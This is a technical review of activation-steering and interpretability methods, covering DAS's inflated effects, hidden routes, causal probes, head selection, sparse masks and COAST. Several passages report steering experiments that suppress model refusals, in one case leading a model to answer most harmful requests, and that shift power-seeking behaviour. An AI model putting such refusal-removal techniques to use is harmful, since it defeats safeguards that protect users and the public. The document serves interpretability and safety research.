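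Several developers of DAS disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They regard a direction that changes only 4% of answers as a failure to find anything, and they point out that a 50% reduction in log odds can be trivial, as when the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. This criticism of the measure is fair, but the model started with average odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in log odds would bring them down to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also argue that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the log odds this much matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

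The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so DAS only had to find a direction that made the model return the other answer. Wu and colleagues would require many training examples and a separate test set.

They also argue that the test for the illusion rejects good directions. Their example is a small network from the original paper. The network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the third coordinate carries x to the output. Yet removing the disconnected part of that coordinate's direction leaves only 20% of the effect.

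That figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. The same calculation leaves 40% of the effect for (1, 1, 0)/√2, the supposedly illusory direction. If we rescale both vectors to length one, both have the full effect. Either way, the test fails to single out the illusory direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here because rotating the coordinates can exchange the roles of the two directions. They argue that no such rotation is available within a real feed-forward block, since it would have to mix the block's activations with the residual stream.

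The remaining disagreement is mostly about what the results mean. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many feed-forward blocks represent an attribute in parts that cancel out. Wu and colleagues see such parts as facts about how networks distribute information, and say that well-supported examples would be interesting evidence of "latent causal structure". Either way, copying the block's whole activation did not produce the effect of the learned direction.

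### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general measurement. They call a learned effect inflated if it exceeds the effect of whole-state patching at the same place. The learned effect can be larger even though the whole activation contains the learned part, because the rest of the activation can push the output the other way.

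To first order, meaning for changes small enough that the output responds in a straight line, the effect of a change is its dot product with the output's gradient. Suppose the gradient is (1, −0.5) and the activation changes by (2, 2):

| Part swapped | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Second coordinate | −0.5 × 2 = −1 |
| Whole activation | 2 − 1 = 1 |

In this approximation, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. The effect of one part is therefore greater than the effect of the whole exactly when the effects of the other parts add up to a negative number.

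The negative part may be a real second attribute. If the second coordinate encoded another difference between the inputs, swapping only the first coordinate would be the right way to isolate the target, and the larger effect of that swap would not be a problem.

But an excess can also appear when the inputs differ in only one respect. For a unit direction d, gradient w and change Δ, the first-order effect of a swap is

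(d·w)(d·Δ)

Let the gradient be (1, 1) and the change (1, 0). Copying the whole activation has an effect of 1. A swap along the direction halfway between the gradient and the change has an effect of 1.21, because it moves the second coordinate by 0.35 even though the inputs don't differ there. A swap along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21 only because it moves the second coordinate back.

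The illusion fits the same formula. In the two-coordinate example at the start of this section, the change is (2, 0) and we can take the gradient to be (0, 1). Applying the whole change has no effect, but applying only its component along one diagonal has an effect of 1, and applying only its component along the other has an effect of −1.

### Why the training objective produces inflated effects

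The usual DAS loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the expected answer. It keeps falling as p approaches 1, even after the edited model has become more confident than it would be on the source input. If there are two possible answers and patching the whole state gives log odds of 3, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. A direction that raises the log odds to 6 reduces the loss to 0.002, so minimizing the loss favors that direction.

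A squared error can remove this incentive. Here the researcher first measures the total effect, which is the change in log odds when the model receives the source input instead of the base input. The loss is then

(effect of the swap − total effect)²

Going too far now costs as much as not going far enough.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these objectives on fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first edited the activation after the last layer at the last token, where patching the whole state has exactly the total effect. They trained one-dimensional DAS on 1,168 combinations of model and task, using the same starting directions for each objective.

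When trained with cross-entropy, the learned direction had an effect significantly larger than the total effect in 1,103 combinations. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total, depending on the model. With squared error, the median difference from the total effect was 3%. Another objective, which trains the edited model to match the source run's probabilities for every next token, gave median effects of 0.91 to 1.06 times the total.

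The geometry explains why so much excess was available. When all the pairs share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the average change in the activation. The ratio is 1 when they point the same way and 1.5 at 60 degrees. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of 3.3.

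A real opposing attribute does not seem to be the main reason DAS exceeds the total effect. In some grammar tasks, the pairs differed in the subject noun as well as its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these pairs so that only the number changed, and DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 combinations of model and task. The excess on RAVEL also persisted on new prompts.

### Excess effects inside the network

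In earlier layers, a single token position usually carries only part of the total effect, so the effect of whole-state patching has to be measured separately at each place. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in six models with up to 1 billion parameters. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places (90%). The median excess at those places was 14% of the total effect.

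At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with one other part of the sentence. Most of these learned effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect and nine in ten below 43%.

Training a subspace to match the total effect doesn't solve the problem, because the subspace must then reproduce at one location an effect that several locations produce together. With that target, the effect of subspaces trained with squared error still exceeded that of whole-state patching by a median of 9% of the total effect, compared with 11% for cross-entropy. When the target was instead the measured effect of whole-state patching at the same location, the excess largely disappeared.

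Much of the excess came from changes in attention. A learned direction can make later tokens attend more to the edited position, even where copying the whole activation does not. Keeping all later attention weights at their unedited values removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

The difference in means did not have this problem. Swapping along it produced about 88% of the effect of whole-state patching, summed over all the places tested. This figure excludes the name task, where the same comparison was not possible. The excess effect therefore depends on which direction is swapped, and training for a larger effect favours directions that produce it. These numbers come from swaps, so they do not carry over to steering vectors added at an arbitrary strength.

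### What changes in a published ranking

CausalGym, a benchmark that Arora and colleagues published in 2024, ranks methods on 29 grammar tasks by how much their swaps change the log odds. DAS ranked first by a wide margin. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS's published scores with those for whole-state patching, a baseline in the benchmark, and found that DAS scored a median of two to three times as much at every model size.

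They also found that the released code swapped the base and source token positions, which affected 19 of the tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. After the researchers corrected the code, the difference in means and the probes scored close to whole-state patching on the 19 affected tasks, but DAS still scored higher.

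DAS ranks high because it has stronger effects than whole-state patching at the same places, not because it better identifies where the model processes grammar. The researchers rebuilt the results for six models and applied whole-state patching at the places where DAS did best. The amount by which DAS exceeded whole-state patching at those places accounted for its entire lead.

The re-analysis still supported CausalGym's account of how a model handles words such as "ever", which need a word like "no" earlier in the sentence. The path CausalGym had traced also appeared with whole-state patching.

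### Checking a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with whole-state patching at the same place:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer. Use the larger result as the reference and give its confidence interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, do not count the excess as stronger evidence that the model uses that place.
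3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the model uses that place at all.

They also suggest repeating the swap with attention held fixed to see how much of the effect depends on changes in attention. The whole check takes at most five edited runs per test pair.

The next table shows its results for Qwen2.5-0.5B and a movie review that begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". The source review has the opposite sentiment. All numbers are multiples of the total effect.

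| Place edited | Whole-state patching | DAS | DAS with attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Just before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Whole-state patching ranks "sweet" at layer 8 as more important than "cherished" at layer 10, but a researcher who looked only at DAS would conclude the opposite.

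The check measures only the size of an effect, so it cannot establish that a direction is the right one. In the small network from the dispute, the supposedly illusory direction passes because it has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than whole-state patching (140.7% versus 123.6%).

Accuracy scores like those of RAVEL and MIB can fail to show that a subspace edit has a stronger effect than patching the whole state, because once whole-state patching gives the right answer for every pair, a stronger effect cannot raise the score. Whole-state patching is also a reference only for how much the target attribute should change. It copies every other attribute too, so it provides no standard for how well an edit should isolate one of them.

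### Whether inflated directions have more side effects

An inflated direction may act through routes that the model doesn't normally use, such as the extra attention to "cherished". Other behaviours might depend on those routes, so inflation could plausibly cause side effects. But Tanyel and Ayvaz measured only the excess effect on the target, not whether inflated directions change other behaviours more than directions trained with a squared error do.

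The theoretical link between unusual activations and side effects is clearer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that swaps often produce activations unlike those from any real input. For example, if normal activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. In experiments, edits with mean differences, sparse autoencoders and DAS all moved activations away from their normal range.

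This can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues also give an example where it isn't, using a difference in means. A small network distinguishes two classes, A and B, and has a unit that computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

This unit is 0 for every normal input of either class. Adding the difference in means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This raises the unit to 0.5, which alone makes the network answer A. The steering seems to work, but it doesn't produce the answer the way a real example of A would.

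The same edit can cause a side effect elsewhere. In an extended version of the network, the unit also contributes to a third answer, C, which depends on a signal from the context. On that input, the network changes its answer from B to C once this signal exceeds 1.25, and the edit lowers that threshold to 0.75. A researcher who tested the edit only where the signal was weak would see the intended answer and miss the side effect.

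Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by adding a term to the DAS loss that pulls each edited activation toward the average of real activations with the intended attribute values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, giving this term a small weight brought activations closer to their normal range without making the swaps less accurate. They warn that this lowers the risk of activating hidden routes but does not eliminate it.

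### How often swaps use hidden routes

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested which swaps succeed for the wrong reason. They added artificial routes to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The routes had no effect on any of the test prompts but could become active during an edit. Liu and Chen then switched the routes off and repeated the swaps to see which successes depended on them.

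DAS often found these added routes. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the routes pushed units outside their normal range, 81–100% of DAS's successful swaps got most of their effect from the routes. When the routes kept every unit within its normal range and only the combination of values was unusual, the share was 6–25%. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%, depending on the model and the kind of route.

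The distance between an edited activation and the nearest normal ones was a poor way to detect added routes. On the pronoun task, swaps that succeeded through an added route were usually closer to normal activations than swaps that succeeded without one, which is a problem for methods that only keep the edited activation close to normal. On GPT-2, Liu and Chen had more success penalizing unusual activations in later layers. Without the penalty, nearly all successful DAS swaps on the pronoun task depended on routes that pushed units outside their normal range. The penalty cut that share to under 5%, but the success rate also fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

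In unmodified models, the researchers found little sign of the problem. With standard methods, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on later units leaving their normal range. The exception was a version of DAS barred from using the most important directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successful swaps on agreement seemed to depend on such units.

These low rates are consistent with the finding that DAS exceeds whole-state patching at 90% of places, because Liu and Chen examined only feed-forward units at the last token, while much of the excess comes from attention. Their test also detected at most 2.6% of the wrong-route successes when each unit stayed within its normal range. Their results are therefore good evidence against one kind of hidden route but weak evidence against the others.

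### Whether independent subspaces avoid the illusion

Another approach is to divide the activation into subspaces before choosing an attribute or looking at the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) does this by learning a rotation and splitting the rotated coordinates into groups. Training makes each activation's coordinates within a group as close as possible to those of its nearest neighbour, which tends to make the groups statistically independent. The method merges any two groups that still share too much information.

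Requiring the subspaces to be independent would rule out the illusion in the two-coordinate example, where the activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Along the two diagonal directions, their coordinates become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71), so each coordinate determines the other. A method that looks for independent subspaces would reject this division and keep the original coordinates, where the second is always 0. More generally, if two subspaces are fully independent, any combination of their usual values can occur on real inputs, so swapping the value in one should not create an unfamiliar combination.

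Real subspaces are only approximately independent, so this argument makes the illusion less likely but doesn't rule it out. In five tests on GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn measured how concentrated the effect of swapping one piece of information was in a single subspace. Their method averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative.

Independent subspaces may still be too broad for steering. At one layer of GPT-2 Small, they had 32 to 128 dimensions and carried information such as the topic, the previous word or the position in the text, though two had no clear interpretation. Swapping the whole topic subspace would change everything the model stores in it. Closely related attributes, such as a city's country and continent, would probably end up in the same subspace, because the method merges groups that share too much information.

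## Choosing directions and components by their effect on the output

Swapping part of an activation requires a second input for every edit, which is awkward for everyday steering. Several methods published in 2026 still steer in the usual way, by adding a vector, but they choose the vector or the parts of the model that receive it by measuring the effect on the output. There is good evidence that this makes steering more effective, but much less evidence that it reduces side effects.

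### What determines the effect of a steering vector

Shafran and Geva's *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* explains why the same vector can work in one context and fail in another. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by adding up the probabilities of next tokens associated with it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal.

Let p_i be the probability of token i, and let r_i be 1 if the token expresses the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the tokens' scores by u = Jv, where J is the matrix of their rates of change. A token gains probability only if its score rises by more than the average:

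change in p_i ≈ p_i (u_i − ū), where ū = Σ_j p_j u_j

Adding this up over the concept's tokens gives the covariance between r and u, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(u) × σ(r) × corr(r, u)

Shafran and Geva name the three factors as follows:

- **Capacity**, σ(u), is how much the vector changes the tokens' scores relative to one another.
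- **Responsiveness**, σ(r), is how easily the concept can gain probability in this context. If its tokens have a total probability of q, this factor is √(q(1 − q)). It is 0.5 when q is 0.5, but only 0.01 when q is 0.0001.
- **Alignment**, corr(r, u), is how closely the changes in the scores match the concept.

Suppose the next token has three options with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and only the first expresses the concept. A vector raises their scores by 1, 2 and 0, for a probability-weighted average of 1.2. To first order, the first token's probability changes by 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.04. The vector suppresses the concept even though it raises the score of the concept's token, because it raises a competing token's score more. The change of −0.04 is the product of three factors: the standard deviation of the score increases (0.87), the standard deviation of an indicator that is 1 for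 the concept's token and 0 for the others (0.40), and the correlation between the two (−0.115).

The researchers tested the formula with 50 concepts on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added difference-in-means vectors to activations from 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. The gain in the concept's probability was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, the vector could suppress the concept. A pattern like this was inevitable for very small edits, because the formula splits the same quantity that the experiment measured into these factors. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that the approximation holds for the edits they made.

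No choice of direction can overcome low responsiveness. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5% of the vocabulary. That cut-off is generous, at about 3,200 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, but the result suggests that steering mostly selects among continuations that were already plausible.

Alignment also matters for side effects, because its square is the share of the variance in the score changes that follows the concept. In one example, the researchers used the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and added a vector for "green". The alignment was 0.88 when they added it at the word "green" and 0.14 at the last word, so the concept accounted for about 77% of the variance at the earlier position and 2% at the last one. At the last word, nearly all of the change affected other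 distinctions between words.

The formula also gives the direction with the highest alignment. To first order, this direction changes the rest of the next-token distribution as little as possible for a given increase in the concept. Shafran and Geva computed it separately for each context and found that it varied greatly. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, and a direction taken from another context kept at most 40% of the alignment. A fixed steering vector is therefore a compromise between contexts, and in many of them it will change the rest of the distribution more than necessary.

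### Restricting a probe to directions that affect the output

A probe can be accurate because of directions that the model hardly uses. Shafran and Geva's causal probes exclude such directions before training. The method uses a sensitivity matrix,

G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

The capacity of a vector v is √(vᵀGv), so the eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that affect the output most. There are few of them. At a typical activation, the sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions. To train a causal probe, the researchers took these steps:

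1. They computed G for activations from texts with and without the concept, for the next token and up to seven after it, and averaged the results.
2. They kept the 128 leading eigenvectors of the average.
3. They trained a logistic probe to detect the concept, projecting its weights back onto the span of these eigenvectors after every update.
4. They scaled the weight vector to length one and used it for steering.

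To test the probes, they steered each model as it continued 16 neutral openings such as "The main takeaway is". A judge model rated each continuation for the concept and for fluency, and the score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings. The median improvement over ordinary probes was 118% on Gemma, 57% on Qwen, 23% on Mistral and 17% on Llama. Detection accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points.

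Most of the improvement came from expressing the concept more strongly, and fluency rose only slightly. Causal probes often did no better than a difference in means, which requires no gradients. Their main advantage is that the same direction can both detect and steer a concept.

The score doesn't include other behaviours, and there is reason to doubt that causal probes protect them. The sensitivity matrix measures how much a direction changes the output, whatever the change is, so the method removes directions that have no effect but can keep ones that have unwanted effects. In the earlier example, formality and length both affect the reply, so both coordinates would remain in the subspace. The causal probe would then point along (2, 1.85), as the ordinary probe does, and steering for formality would still change length.

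The three factors can also help choose which token positions to edit. In another test, Shafran and Geva calculated the product of the factors for every earlier position before each new token, and steered only the quarter of positions with the highest values. This improved the score over steering the same number of random positions in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average. Editing fewer positions might reduce side effects, but they used the same score in this test and didn't measure side effects.

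### Following the gradient of a particular choice

A more specific approach is to find the direction that changes one particular choice between words. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, do this without training a probe. Their method, HDMI, starts with a word the model prefers and a word it should prefer instead. To make the subject of "The key [...] on the table" plural, for instance, it increases the margin

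score of "are" − score of "is"

by repeatedly moving the activation along the margin's gradient.

In the main experiments, they edited the last layer, where each score is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The gradient is then the same at every step. It is the difference between the two words' output weights, w_are − w_is. With the paper's settings of 30 steps of size 1, the whole procedure reduces to

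h' = h + 30(w_are − w_is)

This is ordinary steering with a vector taken from the model's output weights. The vector is certain to increase the model's preference for "are" over "is", so the increase doesn't show how the model represents grammatical number.

The subtraction is important because moving along w_are alone can raise the score of "is" more than the score of "are". For example, if w_is points the same way as w_are but is twice as long, the score of "is" rises twice as much.

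Khorasani and colleagues evaluated the edits with two measures, each based on a separate probe that played no part in the edit:

- **Completeness** is the probability that a probe for the target property gives to the new value after the edit.
- **Selectivity** is 1 if the edit leaves a probe's predictions about another property unchanged, and 0 if they change as much as possible.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. In one dataset of Wikipedia sentences, the target is the grammatical number of the subject, and the other property is the number of a later noun. In "The key to the cabinets", for example, the edit should make the subject plural and leave the information about "cabinets" unchanged. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. AlterRep, PGD and FGSM are earlier methods that use a trained probe to choose the edit.

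| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

HDMI's advantage over AlterRep comes from selectivity. When HDMI raised the new word's score without lowering the old word's score, its completeness fell to 0.74 and its selectivity stayed at 0.81. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, HDMI had a reliability of 0.89.

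On tasks from CausalGym, HDMI's completeness was nearly always close to 1, but its selectivity varied. It did worst on sentences where a word like "who" signals that a noun will be missing later. In one such task on Llama, its selectivity was 0.47, and its reliability was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM. On many other tasks, every method had perfect selectivity. The other property there was the type of the most recent preposition, which may vary too little in CausalGym's fixed templates to test selectivity well.

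These scores are also weaker evidence about side effects than their names suggest. Both measure what probes can read from the edited activation, and the researchers did not evaluate the edits using the model's output. Selectivity covers only one other property, so an edit could leave the probe's prediction about "cabinets" unchanged and still make unrelated words more likely.

One of the paper's examples shows how an edit can affect later text. A version of HDMI that looks several tokens ahead changed "his" to "her" in a sentence about a boy and his bag. The model kept "the boy" as the subject but began the next sentence with "She was very upset and felt not want to talk". The researchers suggest that the gradient had become too weak to change a word that far back. They give no overall results for longer texts.

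### Steering the attention heads that carry a behaviour

HDMI needs a pair of words that express the two values of a property, and a style or attitude spread over a whole reply has no such pair. A researcher may also want to choose which parts of the model to steer, such as specific attention heads, the units within each attention block that separately gather information from other token positions.

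Steering heads selected with probes can make a model less accurate. In *COMPASS* (2026), steering the heads whose outputs best predicted correct answers lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 40.8% to 23.6% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% on Qwen3-4B. Steering heads chosen by their effect on the next token's scores consistently improved accuracy on short-answer maths benchmarks across three models.

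Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, extend this idea to whole replies. To find the heads that make a model write in verse, for example, they took these steps:

1. They wrote 50 pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse", each followed by the same question. They recorded the model's reply to each prompt.
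2. They ran the model on the prose prompt but replaced the output of one head with its output on the verse prompt.
3. They measured how much this patched model favoured the verse reply:

   log P(verse reply) − log P(prose reply)

4. They repeated this for every head and pair of prompts, and ranked the heads by the result.
5. They steered only the highest-ranked heads, for example by adding a separate difference-in-means vector to the output of each.

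The formula doesn't subtract the model's preference without the patch, but this doesn't affect the ranking because that preference is the same for every head. Patching each head separately is slow. A faster version uses gradients to estimate the effect of every head with two forward passes and one backward pass. It had the same average steering success as patching each head separately.

The researchers tested three tasks on three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters: making the model refuse harmless requests, making it more critical of work that the user likes, and making it answer in verse. A reply counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the top rating for the target behaviour, relevance and fluency. The table shows the success rate of steering with a difference in means, averaged across the models and 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads.

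| How the heads were chosen | Refusal | Criticism | Verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| By patching | 42 | 76 | 36 |
| By a linear probe | 31 | 67 | 15 |
| At random | 22 | 59 | 14 |

When the researchers steered by adding a vector to each head's output, patching identified better heads than probes did for every task, with the largest relative advantage on verse. But when they overwrote each output with an average instead, the heads chosen by probes did better for verse on two of the three models.

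These averages include many poor combinations of settings, so they mainly show that patching makes steering work across more settings, not that steering requires patching. On the Qwen model, adding the vectors to every head at the lowest strength succeeded on 94% of prompts for refusal, 100% for criticism and 94% for verse. For refusal, the best result from patching with at most 10% of the heads was 90%.

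Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran the only test of an untargeted ability, measuring accuracy on the MMLU exam. Settings with more successful steering tended to have lower accuracy, and the versions of their method that picked out the smallest sets of heads tended to reduce it most. Steering every head at the lowest strength reduced accuracy very little, despite its high success rate.

A plausible explanation is that steering with fewer heads requires a larger change to each. Suppose four heads have equal effects on a behaviour and act along perpendicular directions. Adding 4 units to one head has the same first-order effect on the behaviour as adding 1 unit to each of the four, but it moves the activation by 4 units instead of 2. The larger change might do more damage to other abilities, even though it involves fewer heads.

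Some of the drop in MMLU scores may also come from the target behaviour itself, since a model steered to refuse or to write in verse may not answer an exam question in the required form. Either way, the results do not support the assumption that steering fewer components causes fewer side effects. Unlike multi-task DAS, which penalises a subspace for changing other attributes, the ranking does not penalise a head for also carrying other behaviours.

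Success also depended on the kind of prompt. On new datasets, the success rate was 10–30% for criticism, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse, depending on the model.

### Learning which coordinates to edit

Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, try to limit side effects by editing only some of an activation's coordinates. Their method, CAS-BiPO, learns a steering vector v and a mask m:

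h' = h + α(m ⊙ v)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each entry of v by the corresponding entry of m. The mask's entries can take any value from 0 to 1 during training but are either 0 or 1 during steering, so the edit leaves some coordinates unchanged.

Each training example is a question with two replies, one that shows the target behaviour and one that doesn't. Training adjusts v and m so that adding the vector favours the first reply and subtracting it favours the second. An extra term is meant to push entries of the mask toward zero until a chosen share (70%, 80% or 90%) is inactive.

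Doan and colleagues justify the method with the front-door condition, a rule from statistics for estimating a cause's effect without running an experiment. The usual example is smoking and cancer. Suppose a hidden gene makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get cancer, so comparing smokers with non-smokers is misleading. If smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and the gene doesn't affect tar directly, researchers can still estimate the effect. They work out how smoking changes tar, then how tar changes cancer among people with the same smoking habits, and combine the two. This requires three things:

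- The cause affects the outcome only through the measured intermediate step.
- Nothing hidden affects both the cause and the intermediate step.
- The cause accounts for everything else that links the intermediate step to the outcome.

It also requires data in which each relevant value of the intermediate step occurs at each level of the cause. For example, the data must include smokers with little tar and non-smokers with a lot.

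In CAS-BiPO, the cause is the model's input, the intermediate step is the activation at one layer, and the outcome is the reply. A transformer meets the three requirements if the intermediate step includes the residual stream at every token position, because all information from the input must pass through it to reach later layers. The activation at a single position is not enough, since later attention blocks can read from the other positions.

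The requirement about data fails because the layers are deterministic. A given input always produces the same activation at a given layer, so every other value has a probability of zero for that input. Doan and colleagues argue instead that the requirement holds because the early layers are deterministic and smooth. A steered activation may not occur for any input, in which case no amount of data from ordinary runs would show what it does.

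This failure matters little in practice, because researchers can edit the activation and run the rest of the model. The front-door condition is useful when such an experiment is impossible. CAS-BiPO's training relies on these edits, so it doesn't need the condition to hold.

The mask is a larger problem because the condition concerns the whole activation, but a masked edit changes only some of its coordinates. The others still carry information from the input to the reply. The paper extends the argument to masked edits by assuming that the mask contains every coordinate that matters for the target behaviour.

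Even if that assumption held, editing the coordinates could still have side effects. The same coordinates could carry both power-seeking and honesty, in which case editing them would change both. The front-door condition concerns all the routes from one cause to one outcome, so coordinates can satisfy it and still affect other outcomes. Single coordinates are especially likely to have several functions.

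### What the sparse vectors achieved

Doan and colleagues compared CAS-BiPO with BiPO, which uses the same kind of training without a mask, on Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B. A judge model scored the first three behaviours from 1 to 4. The jailbreak score is the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered, so lower is better. The ranges cover the results from the three masks.

| Behaviour | BiPO, all coordinates | CAS-BiPO |
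|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.94 | 2.86–2.87 |
| Hallucination | 3.84 | 3.73–3.77 |
| Wealth-seeking | 3.98 | 3.96 |
| Harmful requests answered (%) | 0.0 | 1.7–2.3 |

The masked vectors were therefore almost as effective as the full ones at this strength. At half the strength, the model answered 82% of harmful requests with BiPO and 49% with CAS-BiPO.

The masks were less sparse than the targets suggest. The paper describes the vectors as using 10–30% of the coordinates, but it also reports that training deactivated only 66–71% of the mask's entries for power-seeking and wealth-seeking, and 55–57% for hallucination and jailbreaks. That leaves about 29–45% of the coordinates in use. The target hardly affected the result for power-seeking. This may be because the sparsity term, as the paper defines it, has a random sign at each training step, so it cancels out on average.

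The researchers also edited layer 15 with a mask containing 26.7% of the coordinates and found that these accounted for 94.3% of the change in activations at layer 16. They present this as evidence that the mask finds the coordinates responsible for the behaviour. But most of the change would fall on the edited coordinates even if they had nothing to do with power-seeking, because the residual stream carries the edit forward unchanged and only one more layer adds to it in between.

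The paper claims that sparse steering reduces off-target effects, but it reports no scores for untargeted behaviours. The jailbreak experiment doesn't show whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests. To test the claim, researchers would need to choose steering strengths at which the full and masked vectors change the target behaviour equally, then compare their effects on a broad set of other behaviours.

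## Reducing the damage done by the edit itself

The main alternative to finding a better causal subspace is to keep the existing steering direction and apply it differently. Researchers can move activations along a path that disturbs other features less, edit only the tokens that need it, or keep several steering targets in separate subspaces.

### The cost of moving an activation

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, treat side effects as unwanted movement along the directions of other features. Let h be the original activation and x the edited one, both scaled to length one. If f is the direction of some other feature, the edit changes the activation's extent along it by f·(x − h). Averaging the square of this change over all the other features gives the collateral damage:

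(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Their method, COAST, looks for the x with the least damage that still has length one and a fixed alignment with the target direction d, so that d·x = α. It then restores the activation's original length.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so the researchers replaced Σ with the second moments of ordinary activations, computed by averaging hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. With this choice, a change gets a large penalty if it lies along directions in which activations on ordinary text are typically large.

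The search starts from an existing method called Slerp, which rotates h toward d until the alignment is right. Slerp is the best solution if a change of a given size does the same damage in every direction. COAST then adjusts the result to reduce the damage, without changing its length or its alignment with d.

A simpler linear version shows what Σ does. Ignore the fixed length and look for the cheapest change δ that satisfies d·δ = 1. The solution is

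δ = Σ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

Suppose the target direction is (1, 0) and Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], so the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The plain edit, (1, 0), costs 1. The cheapest edit is (1, −0.8), which costs

1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

Many features in this example lie close to the direction (1, 1), so lowering the second coordinate while raising the first cancels most of the movement along that direction. But if both coordinates average zero, the second is normally about 0.8 higher when the first is 1 higher. The edit that changes the features least overall lowers the second by about 0.8 instead, creating a combination that rarely occurs with ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues showed that such combinations can activate parts of a network that are normally inactive.

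### How well COAST works

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, steering them to stop refusing requests. They measured unrelated abilities with six benchmarks of 100 questions each.

On Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between collateral damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on every benchmark, in data that combined COAST and plain vector addition at many strengths. Stronger steering tends to increase the damage and reduce accuracy, so the plain distance between x and h might predict accuracy equally well. The correlation therefore doesn't show that weighting by Σ helps.

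At equal steering success, COAST kept up to 20% more accuracy than vector addition. It generated text only 0.9–4.0% more slowly than the unsteered model. COAST's results were much closer to those of Slerp, which ignores Σ. The table shows averages over all steering strengths.

| Model | Slerp: steering success | COAST: steering success | Slerp: accuracy | COAST: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
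| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
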